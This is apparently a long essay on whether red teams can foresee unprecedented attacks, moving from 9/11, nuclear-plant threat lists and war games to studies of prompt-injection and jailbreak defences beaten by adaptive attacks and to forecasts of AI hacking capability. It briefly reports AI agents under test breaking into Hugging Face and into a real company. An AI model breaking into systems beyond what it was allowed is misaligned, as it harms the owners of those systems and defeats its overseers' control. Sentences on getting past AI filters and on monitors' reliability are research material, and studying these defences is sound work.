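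Some experts argued for planning around past attacks. A few months before the September 2001 attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to reorganise counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because they would not make up most of the terrorism the country faced or account for most of its costs. He was badly wrong about the costs, though right about the number of attacks. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Clarke described a view of the group as a nuisance that killed about twenty people every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, it would have taken more than two centuries to kill as many people as died on the day of the attacks. Even Clarke, when he urged officials to picture the aftermath of an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead.

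The 9/11 Commission thinks a red team reasoning as al Qaeda would soon have noticed that the plan required a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Analysts could then have watched for suspicious people taking flying lessons. In late August 2001, the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested in Minnesota, but it had no effect on the warnings they gave. The commission knew the plot when it chose this example, so the example makes the clue look easier to spot than it was. Still, almost any plan to crash an airliner into a building requires a pilot, and a red team could have worked that out without knowing the target or date.

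Past hijackings also shaped what people on board expected, and crews had trained for hijackers who wanted to negotiate. SKMurphy points out that the people on the fourth plane knew about the earlier crashes and fought the hijackers, the opposite of the standard advice. They died, but the plane never reached its target. The method depended on its victims not having seen it before, and within a couple of hours it was already less effective.

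Several defences that the 9/11 Commission lists, such as stronger cockpit doors and searches of passengers whom the screening system had flagged, would also have helped against ordinary hijackers. A presidential commission on aviation security had criticised lax screening in the late 1990s without mentioning suicide hijackings. Better protection against ordinary hijackings might have prevented the September 11 attacks, although the hijackers could have changed their plan in response.

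### The nuclear regulator's list of attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the attacks that American nuclear power plants must withstand. This definition, called the design basis threat, includes how many attackers the guards must be able to stop and what weapons the attackers might carry. Mock attackers then test the guards against it, so anything the NRC leaves out tends to be missing from both the defence and the test.

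Past attacks have shaped the list. In February 1993, terrorists set off a van bomb at the World Trade Center, and that same month a man drove a station wagon through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the list the following year. It strengthened the requirements again in April 2003, in response to September 11.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that revision in 2006 and found the process generally logical. Specialists had studied what terrorists had shown they could do, and the new version covered more attackers, bigger vehicle bombs and a longer list of weapons. But when the NRC asked the nuclear industry to comment on drafts, the industry objected to certain weapons, and NRC staff changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials said that further study of the intelligence explained the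 changes, and the GAO did not show otherwise. The GAO still concluded that the NRC had created the appearance of basing the changes on what companies could reasonably defend against rather than on what terrorists might do.

A regulator can reasonably decide that defending against a weapon costs too much. But if it records that decision by removing the weapon from its description of the threat, mock attackers don't use the weapon, the plant passes, and the gap no longer appears in the results. The 9/11 Commission noticed a similar habit elsewhere in government, where agencies match their mission to their abilities by "defining away the hardest part of their job".

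An attack can have a famous precedent and still be left off the list of threats that guards must be prepared to stop. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided against making nuclear plants' guards responsible for stopping a hijacked airliner, which it regarded as a job for the military and the aviation authorities. Two years later it required the designers of new reactors to assess the effects of such a crash.

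### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a war game meant to try out new ways of fighting. It combined computer simulation with live exercises and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. The military gave the team unusual freedom at first, then took much of it away.

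Van Riper expected the American side to listen to his radios and telephones, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the Americans issued an ultimatum and moved their fleet into the Gulf, he attacked first. In the simulation, a barrage of cruise missiles, together with small boats carrying explosives, sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. None of these weapons was new, and al Qaeda had nearly sunk a US destroyer with a boat full of explosives two years earlier. The attack surprised the American side because it combined simple methods at a scale and time they had not prepared for.

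The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the game. According to Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), they then told Van Riper to expose his air defences and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest. The military command that ran the game later acknowledged in its report that it had restricted the red team to the point where the ending was scripted.

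Restarting was defensible because thousands of real troops were waiting to take part and the organisers had other ideas to test. Defenders of the exercise also argue that the simulation had put the ships closer to shore than a commander would have chosen in a real crisis. One simulated battle can't establish that Van Riper's attack would have worked. To settle that, the organisers should have corrected the ships' positions and let him try again. By scripting the rest, they lost the chance to learn whether their new methods would work against an opponent who adapted.

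### Attacks that computer scientists described first

In computing, a researcher can often build a new attack and show that it works. This answers the common objection that the attack wouldn't work, but it doesn't show whether criminals will use it.

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described extortion by encryption in *Cryptovirology*. The attacker puts a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it, into a virus. On the victim's computer, the virus generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the random key. The victim must then pay the attacker, who alone holds the private key that can recover the random key. An expert who analyzes the virus finds only the public key and so can't unlock the files. Young and Yung built a working version.

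The attack Young and Yung described in 1996 had a cruder precedent. In 1989 victims received floppy disks in the post with a program that scrambled their file names and demanded money, but experts could extract the key from the program. Criminals tried stronger encryption in the 2000s, and the business grew rapidly after CryptoLocker appeared in 2013 and took payment in bitcoin, 17 years after Young and Yung's paper. They had the mechanism right and had even suggested that attackers might demand electronic money, but nobody could have used their work to predict when the crime would spread. A company that took them seriously in 1996 could still have taken the cheap, useful precaution of checking that it could restore its files from offline copies, which would also have prepared it for fires and failed disks.

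The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, prepared for an attack that hardly anyone outside the project knew about. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack, called differential cryptanalysis, around 1990. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from patterns in how the results differ. The method defeated several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the design team had known of the attack by 1974 and chosen the cipher's internal tables to withstand it. The team had kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA.

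This is good evidence that defenders can find a new kind of attack by trying to break their own design. But they didn't find everything. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a method the designers had not specially strengthened DES against. The attack that ended confidence in the cipher was the simplest one, trying every key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned in 1977 that the keys were too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

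Spectre and Meltdown were important discoveries that criminals seem hardly to have used. Researchers at Google and several universities revealed these weaknesses in January 2018, after many processors had been vulnerable for years. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. By timing how quickly the processor fetches particular data, an attacker's program can work out secrets it should not be able to read.

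The lack of recorded crime has several possible explanations. Manufacturers and software companies issued protections, some of which slowed computers down, and most thieves have easier methods, such as phishing. Such an attack may also leave nothing in ordinary logs, so incident records could miss it. The record can't show whether a company that spent heavily on protection prevented attacks or wasted its money. The case for spending was stronger for cloud providers, whose customers run their own programs on shared processors, than for the owner of a single office computer.

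### Known flaws and zero-days today

The reported share of exploited vulnerabilities that are zero-days depends heavily on the source. The security company VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities with their first public evidence of exploitation in 2025. For about 29% of them, that evidence dated from on or before the day the vulnerability was published. Mandiant, using a smaller sample from 2023, classed 97 of 138 exploited vulnerabilities, or 70%, as zero-days. VulnCheck draws on a wide range of public reports and includes many old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit, which helps explain its lower share.

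Both figures count vulnerabilities, so they don't show what share of break-ins involve a zero-day. A flaw that one spy agency used against three targets counts the same as one that thousands of criminals used against everyone who had not installed the patch. Known flaws suit widespread attacks, so zero-days probably account for a much smaller share of attacks than of vulnerabilities. This supports fixing known flaws first, but it is weaker evidence about unprecedented attacks because most zero-days belong to familiar types of flaw.

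### Warnings about attacks that never came

People study Pearl Harbor and September 11 because the attacks succeeded, and because investigators then searched the files for anyone who had foreseen them. With enough files, they can nearly always find someone. Northridge recalls a professor who told an audience on 5 December 1941 that Japan would attack the United States, probably that weekend, and would almost certainly raid Hawaii as a diversion. Well-known experts who met that same weekend agreed that the United States was unlikely to be drawn into a Pacific war. The professor deserves credit, but his success doesn't show how reliable such predictions were, because nobody has collected the lectures that predicted attacks on other weekends.

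Defenders who take unlikely dangers seriously still have to choose which ones to prepare for, and some have chosen wrongly. The sabotage that Short feared on Oahu did not come, and guarding against it left his planes more exposed to air attack. Before 2001, American intelligence applied its methods for anticipating surprise most carefully to al Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the September 11 hijackers carried knives.

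The number of warnings makes genuine ones harder to pick out. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports. If one report in 100,000 is genuine, and analysts recognise 90% of genuine reports but wrongly flag 1% of the others, they will raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every true one. Officials will soon stop listening. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more.

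A red team's task is easier in one respect, because it has to find out whether an attack would work and what would stop it, but not when it will come. Clarke's exercise required a few officials and a scenario, whereas keeping fighters permanently on alert around every large city would have been very expensive. The many failed predictions are therefore a stronger argument against building costly defences for every imagined attack than against testing a few of those attacks.

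Listing candidate attacks is also fairly easy. Ahead of the 25th anniversary of September 11, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) named cyberattacks, the power grid, artificial intelligence and biological threats as possible elements of the next strategic attack, along with capabilities that nobody has fully contemplated. The officials of 1941 and 1999 also had lists, but they misjudged which entries were realistic, judging partly by what an enemy had done before or what they would have done in the enemy's place.

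This pattern may partly reflect how such cases come to light. The historical record probably overstates how often defenders had the right idea, because only attacks that somebody imagined and dismissed leave a memo for investigators to find. Computing offers a partial check on this bias, because researchers sometimes find a weakness before an enemy does. Processors vulnerable to Spectre were in use for years before anyone published the attack, and during that time no ranking of known attacks would have led a red team to test for it.

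## Do AI defences that pass tests on known attacks withstand new ones?

Historical records can't show how often defenders overlook an attack, but researchers can get closer to an answer by testing AI defences. They can set some attacks aside while designing a defence and try them afterwards (held-out attacks), or they can take a defence that passed its published tests and try harder to break it.

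### Two ways for a test to mislead

A defence that did well in testing can fail later because the testers tried the relevant class of attack too weakly or because they left that class out entirely.

A team can address weak testing by putting more skill, time or computing power into the attacks already on its list, but it has to add a missing class to the list. Prevalence weighting directly causes missing classes, because a class with no recorded attacks gets no effort. It causes weak testing less directly, when a team replays recorded attacks, sees them fail, and decides that the class needs no more work.

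### Strong scores from weak tests

In 2017, researchers who published defences for image classifiers against slightly altered pictures hardly ever tested them with attacks designed specifically to beat them, but by 2020 they tested nearly all new defences this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 of the newer defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one.

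Tramèr and colleagues kept to each defence's rules, including the limit on how far an attacker may change a picture, and used only techniques already in the literature. With one defence, the classifier labelled 35% of attacked pictures correctly under its creators' main attack and 15% under the new one. With another, accuracy dropped from about 57% to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same classifier scored with no defence. With a third, it dropped from 30% to 11%, although Tramèr and colleagues thought that defence's creators seemed to have done everything right.

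This is weak testing within a known class of attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they did not drop any that proved hard to break. They also note that an attack tailored to a defence should almost always do better than one that ignores it, so if the two do equally well, the tailoring was probably poor.

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers 12 defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

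The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection while doing office tasks. The researchers ran one well-known fixed attack, then an automated search that made up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
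|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

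The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show which of the eight set-ups was safest. Adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the set-up. The Protect AI figures leave out a few tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but Gemini then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% with no defence.

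As a group, human contestants did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares many contestants with one run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%.

The attackers in this study had generous budgets, and against some filters the search had access to the filter's confidence. The study tested whether a defence could be beaten at all, so its figures don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Still, successful searches were usually quick, taking a median of 13 to 110 attempts depending on the model and defence. The fixed test was also very weak because it used a single template. A varied set of old attacks would probably have exposed more weaknesses.

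The problem also affects AI monitors, which watch AI models for bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in November 2026 that one monitor's measured reliability varied widely depending on the test attacks.

A smaller study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested seven defences on two small open models, comparing the most successful fixed attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one model, and by 11.5 percentage points on the other. These figures may overstate the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked as vulnerable.

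### Stronger attackers in 2026

By autumn 2026 the newest models had become much harder to fool. Attacks that people devised in public contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had improved less than it appeared. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), they had a group of cooperating AI agents carry out the attacks.

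One test used 100 scenarios in which an AI model carries out a user's task and reads data that attackers control. An attack succeeded only if the model took one exact action unrelated to the task. Some attacks succeeded against even the most robust models when the attackers were at their strongest, and several leading open models showed very little resistance.

The actions were harmless, such as logging somebody's vital signs during a request to book a tutor. This let Kurakin and colleagues measure whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. A model that took these actions might refuse plainly harmful ones. The tests also ran without Google's protections outside the model, so its products should be safer than these results suggest. However, an attacker can sometimes build a harmful act out of steps that each look innocent.

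Every model they tested became less resistant when they gave the attacking agents a more capable AI model. The class of attack and the target stayed the same, so this is another case of weak testing, this time because attackers had become more capable since the old test. They also tried the one adaptive attacker whose code other researchers could still download and run, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. Adaptive tests therefore go out of date as fixed ones do, and a team that relied on this one would have reported an excellent result.

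Live contests suggest that human attackers haven't run out of ideas either. Gray Swan, which organises such contests, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a November 2026 challenge and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real attempts aren't independent, though, and nearly three quarters of the contestants never succeeded.

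These studies are weaker evidence against prevalence weighting than they may seem, because prompt injection was already on every tester's list. A red team could have given it twice its share of the effort and still measured a 0% attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini by replaying one template. The team needed better prompt injections, and moving effort to unknown kinds of attack would not have produced them.

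### Defences that meet a class for the first time

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately left some types of attack out of training to see how image classifiers would handle them. They trained 48 models, each against particular types of altered picture, and then tested them on other types, such as simulated fog and snow.

Some types of attack are harder to resist than others, so they scored each model against the best that anyone could do by preparing for that type. For an attack *A* at six strengths, the score is

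100 × Σ Acc(*A*, *k*) / Σ Best(*A*, *k*),

where Acc is the model's accuracy at strength *k* and Best is the highest accuracy that they reached by training against *A* itself. A score of 50 therefore means that the model is half as accurate as one that knew what was coming. The table shows models trained against the attack that most papers used.

| Strength of the familiar attack in training | Score on the familiar attack | Mean score on six unseen types |
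|---|---|---|
| No such training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Preparing for the familiar attack also helped against the unseen ones up to a point, but beyond that it reduced protection against them. A developer who looked only at results on the familiar attack would choose strength 16 and unknowingly lose almost five points on the unseen types.

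Training against a different standard attack worked better, with a mean of 50.7 on the unseen types. Training against both familiar attacks at once took twice the computing power and raised the mean to only 50.9. A defence built for known attacks can therefore give about half the protection that advance knowledge would, which is useful but far from enough. Kang and colleagues also tried a general method that uses no attacks and instead mixes random changes into ordinary training pictures. It raised one standard classifier's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 without making it worse at ordinary pictures, whereas the best attack training cut accuracy on those from 86.7% to 76.8%.

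The experiment shows the effect of missing classes of attack, but the six unseen types are fairly mild, since they all distort a picture that the classifier still receives. None is as different from the known attacks as the bag over the stop sign that Gilmer and colleagues described, and a defence might do much worse against something like that.

Malware provides a test with real attackers. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined two well-known malware detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware the detector catches. A perfect score is 1.

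Researchers often shuffle all their apps together, train a malware detector on some of them and test it on the rest. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two detectors this way, and the first scored 0.91 and the second 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.32. Shuffling makes the test too easy because nearly every malware family ends up in the training data, including families that would have been new to a detector in real use. On malware older than their training data, the detectors scored 0.76 and 0.49. Older malware was easier to detect than newer malware, probably because later apps include descendants of earlier families.

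An unrealistic mix of apps could hide the whole decline. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even though they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones.

These results show missing classes more than weak testing, though the two are hard to separate here because a new malware family may rely on an old mechanism and harmless apps also changed over those years. The malware's creators probably weren't trying to beat these two research detectors, so an attacker who studied the detectors might have lowered the scores further. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that regular retraining, the obvious remedy, may not keep detectors' performance consistent over time.

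### Filters for language models

Many companies put a separate filter in front of a language model to catch harmful requests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a small test of one such filter, LlamaGuard, which blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It did substantially worse when the researchers put the same requests into three kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. Since the requests had not changed, the likely cause is the lack of training on those jailbreaks.

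Another comparison is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests filters on public benchmarks and on newly written prompts. Every filter did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points. The filters may have been overfitted to the benchmarks, or their training data may have included the benchmark prompts. If it did, the benchmark scores partly measured memorisation, and scores would have dropped even if the new prompts belonged to familiar classes of attack.

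However, a defence can stop kinds of attack that were missing from its training. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) normally learns from three families of harmful prompt: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and jailbreaks produced by an algorithm. It then rejects 96.6% of attacks on average. Trained on plain requests alone, it still rejected 96.4%. Trained on only one of the jailbreak families, it rejected 98.3% or 97.2%, depending on the family, but refused slightly more requests that it should have allowed. But the attacks were established kinds of jailbreak, and the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had high rejection rates on those before anyone adapted an attack to them.

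The variety of attacks used to train a defence seems to matter more than their number. He et al. observe that an automated attacker tends to find one approach that works and produce many versions of it, so thousands of extra examples may add little coverage. They rewarded their attacker for finding approaches unlike its earlier ones and trained a defence on the resulting attacks. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against one model and 3.8% against the other, and none reached 10%. The models were small and all six attacks were automated, so skilled people might still get through.

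Their defence checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for, whereas most filters check whether a piece of text looks like an attack. In principle, their approach also covers attacks that nobody has recorded, much as OpenAI's newer detectors look for unauthorised access whatever technique led to it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to get a model to reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited this defence because the programmers knew exactly which secrets to look for, but nobody can write such a precise check for "harmful advice".

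Other designs limit which actions an agent may take, or make it plan its actions before it reads untrusted data. *The Attacker Moves Second* leaves out the designs that plan first because most of its attacks could not have worked against them, though it notes that these designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that nobody yet knew whether defences that limit an agent's actions would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

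### Learning from one example

A defence may not need to stop a new attack the first time, as long as it learns quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response*, using six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, then measured how well the strategy worked.

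The best method had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each attack strategy and retrained the filter on them. After one example of each strategy, the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategy and more than 15 for variants the filter had not seen. The defence refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. Without the imitations, the attacks' average success rate across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with them.

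This is the most encouraging result of the group for anyone worried about unprecedented attacks. It suggests that a missing class of attack can stop being dangerous soon after somebody notices it. But the "unseen" attacks were modified versions of strategies that the defence had just learned about. The experiment shows that a defence can recover after meeting a new class, but not that it would resist a seventh strategy with no example to learn from.

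How much that matters depends on how much harm occurs before the repair. Suppose criminals use a new jailbreak 10,000 times, it works every time at first, and the developer retrains the filter after 100 uses. If retraining cut the success rate 240-fold, about 41 of the remaining 9,900 attempts would succeed, for a total of 141 successes instead of 10,000. If the criminals switched to variants and the cut were only 15-fold, the total would be about 760. Either way, the developer would prevent more than 90% of the harm. Quick patches come too late if the first use is catastrophic, a limit that Wang and colleagues noted and Peng and colleagues accept.

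They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The filter cannot learn from an attack that nobody notices. Criminals who know how the filter learns might look for attacks that exploit that process, and the experiment did not test such attacks.

Several later defences try to shorten the delay. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a filter that flags requests unlike those it knows and updates itself as new attacks appear. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) addresses an imbalance in most existing systems, where attackers learn from every failed attempt but the defence does not. It proposes a defence that records the attacks it meets and uses them to improve. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) use several cooperating AI agents with a store of knowledge about past attacks, and report that the system detected 93.1% of attacks across more than ten representative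 jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks were already known, so the figure is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new class of attack when it first appears.

A red team could use this work to narrow its search to the missing attack classes that a quick repair can't deal with, either because the first attack would do great damage or because nobody would notice it.

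## Can a jump in AI capability, and what comes of it, be foreseen?

A red team preparing for stronger AI models has to guess how capable the models will be and what the models, or the people using them, will do. Forecasters have had some success predicting capability, at least a year or so ahead. Behaviour is harder to predict, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face.

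### Do new abilities appear without warning?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues studied "emergent abilities", sudden jumps in language models' scores on some tasks. These jumps suggested that nobody could foresee a dangerous ability by watching weaker models. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness depends heavily on how researchers grade the answers, so the same improvement can look sudden on one measure and smooth on another.

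Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then finishes the task with probability *p*²⁰. If *p* rises from 80% to 90% and then to 98%, the chance of finishing goes from about 1% to 12% to 67%. An evaluator who grades only finished tasks will therefore see almost no progress and then a jump, even though the model's accuracy on each step rose steadily.

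For an attack, though, usually only the finished task matters, because an intruder who completes 19 of 20 steps may leave with nothing. Real intruders can often retry a failed step, which makes the jump less steep. Defenders could get earlier warning by grading each step, but they can't do this for an attack that nobody has described, because they don't know its steps.

### A forecast from early 2025

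Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict, about a year in advance, how the best AI agents would score on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, Cybench on capture-the-flag challenges, and RE-Bench on the engineering side of AI research.

They worked in two steps. From a model's release date they predicted its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and from the rating they predicted its benchmark score:

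rating = *c* × date + *d*

score = *σ*(*e* × rating + *f*)

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. They estimated *c* and *d* from the leading models at each date, and *e* and *f* from all the models they had.

To check the method, they sorted 38 older models by release date into four groups. They fitted the equations to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these forecasts reached only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the method is a year ahead.

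Scores also depend on how hard people try to get the best out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62.2% with the best public set-up. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for low and high effort. The table compares the high-effort forecasts with results from Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), including those for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described in April 2026.

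| Benchmark | Forecast score for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% (95% interval) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | Leading models scored about 80% in early 2026, then Mythos scored 93% |
| Cybench | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | Mythos completed every task |

The software forecast did well. It was about seven points too high for early 2026, which is less than the typical error in the trials, and a model passed 90% within weeks of the central estimate. The Cybench forecast was far too slow. Mythos reached 90% at least eight months before the central estimate, at the very edge of the interval. If Mythos had several attempts at each task, its score is somewhat inflated, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

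Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious. Most of their data came from before companies began training models to reason at length, and few people had tried hard to get high scores on Cybench. They were also less certain about how late a capability might arrive than about how early. For RE-Bench, their interval for when an agent would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan around.

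### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum and gave his figures in testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026. He argued that the latest models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. AI companies pay for the Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies may benefit if the public sees their models' abilities as predictable, although that would also make poor preparation harder to excuse.

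His main numerical evidence is the SWE-bench forecast, which concerns programming rather than hacking. He mentions Mythos's perfect result on Cybench but doesn't compare it with the Cybench forecast in the same paper, which supports the opposite conclusion.

He also lists cases in which AI found previously unknown flaws. One system found a flaw in a widely used database in the summer of 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 flaws with AI in the spring of 2025, and Google's agent had found about 20 by that August. These cases show that the ability existed well before Mythos, but not how fast it was growing, because the teams were searching different software with different amounts of effort.

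A stronger point in his favour is that another company's model soon showed hacking ability similar to that of Mythos. By the end of April 2026, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. If hacking ability did jump that spring, it jumped at more than one company.

Even the programming scores show a sharper recent jump when they are measured as odds of success. The best scores were roughly 60% at the start of 2025 and 80% a year later, and then Mythos scored 93%. That last gain is smaller in percentage points, but the odds went from 1.5 to 1, to 4 to 1, to 13 to 1, so they grew 2.7-fold over a year and then 3.3-fold within a few months. The S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used treats equal multiples of the odds as equal gains in the underlying rating. On that scale, Mythos gained more in a few months than the leading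 models had in the year before. It still scored near the forecast because the earlier models had fallen below the forecast. These are round figures, but they show how a model can be on trend and still be a sudden improvement over earlier models.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that such arguments can be settled. Benchmark scores can usually rank two models, but they can't measure the distance between them, so a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all is transformative. If Lewis is right, nobody can give a general answer to whether Mythos was a jump. A red team doesn't need a general answer, because it needs to know whether models can now do some particular thing, such as escape the system that confines them.

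### The trend itself got steeper

The most widely quoted trend comes from the evaluation group METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, time horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A forecaster who started from a horizon of one hour would expect about 6 hours after 20 months at the old rate and about 46 hours at the new one. What counts as "on trend" therefore depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to draw the line.

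The post also predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. METR reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so a slowdown might be hard to spot.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, although its tasks are in software engineering. Security raises a different problem, because the graph's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. An attacker who can run a model a thousand times doesn't need that success rate, so an attack may become practical well before the time horizon reaches it.

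### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI set its Critical threshold for cybersecurity before any of its models had reached it. The threshold covers models that can attack many well-protected systems unaided. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and called the result a "potential shift in capabilities".

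By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model scored perfectly on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

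OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, and it reached the next level, Critical, about seven months later. The thresholds defined what to look for but not when to expect it, and the company had to pause the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. With a dated forecast, even one as rough as the Cybench forecast, it might have finished those rules before the tests.

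The threshold also describes what one model can do. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. In July, agents running on that model and an unreleased one of similar size together found previously unknown flaws and broke into a real company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

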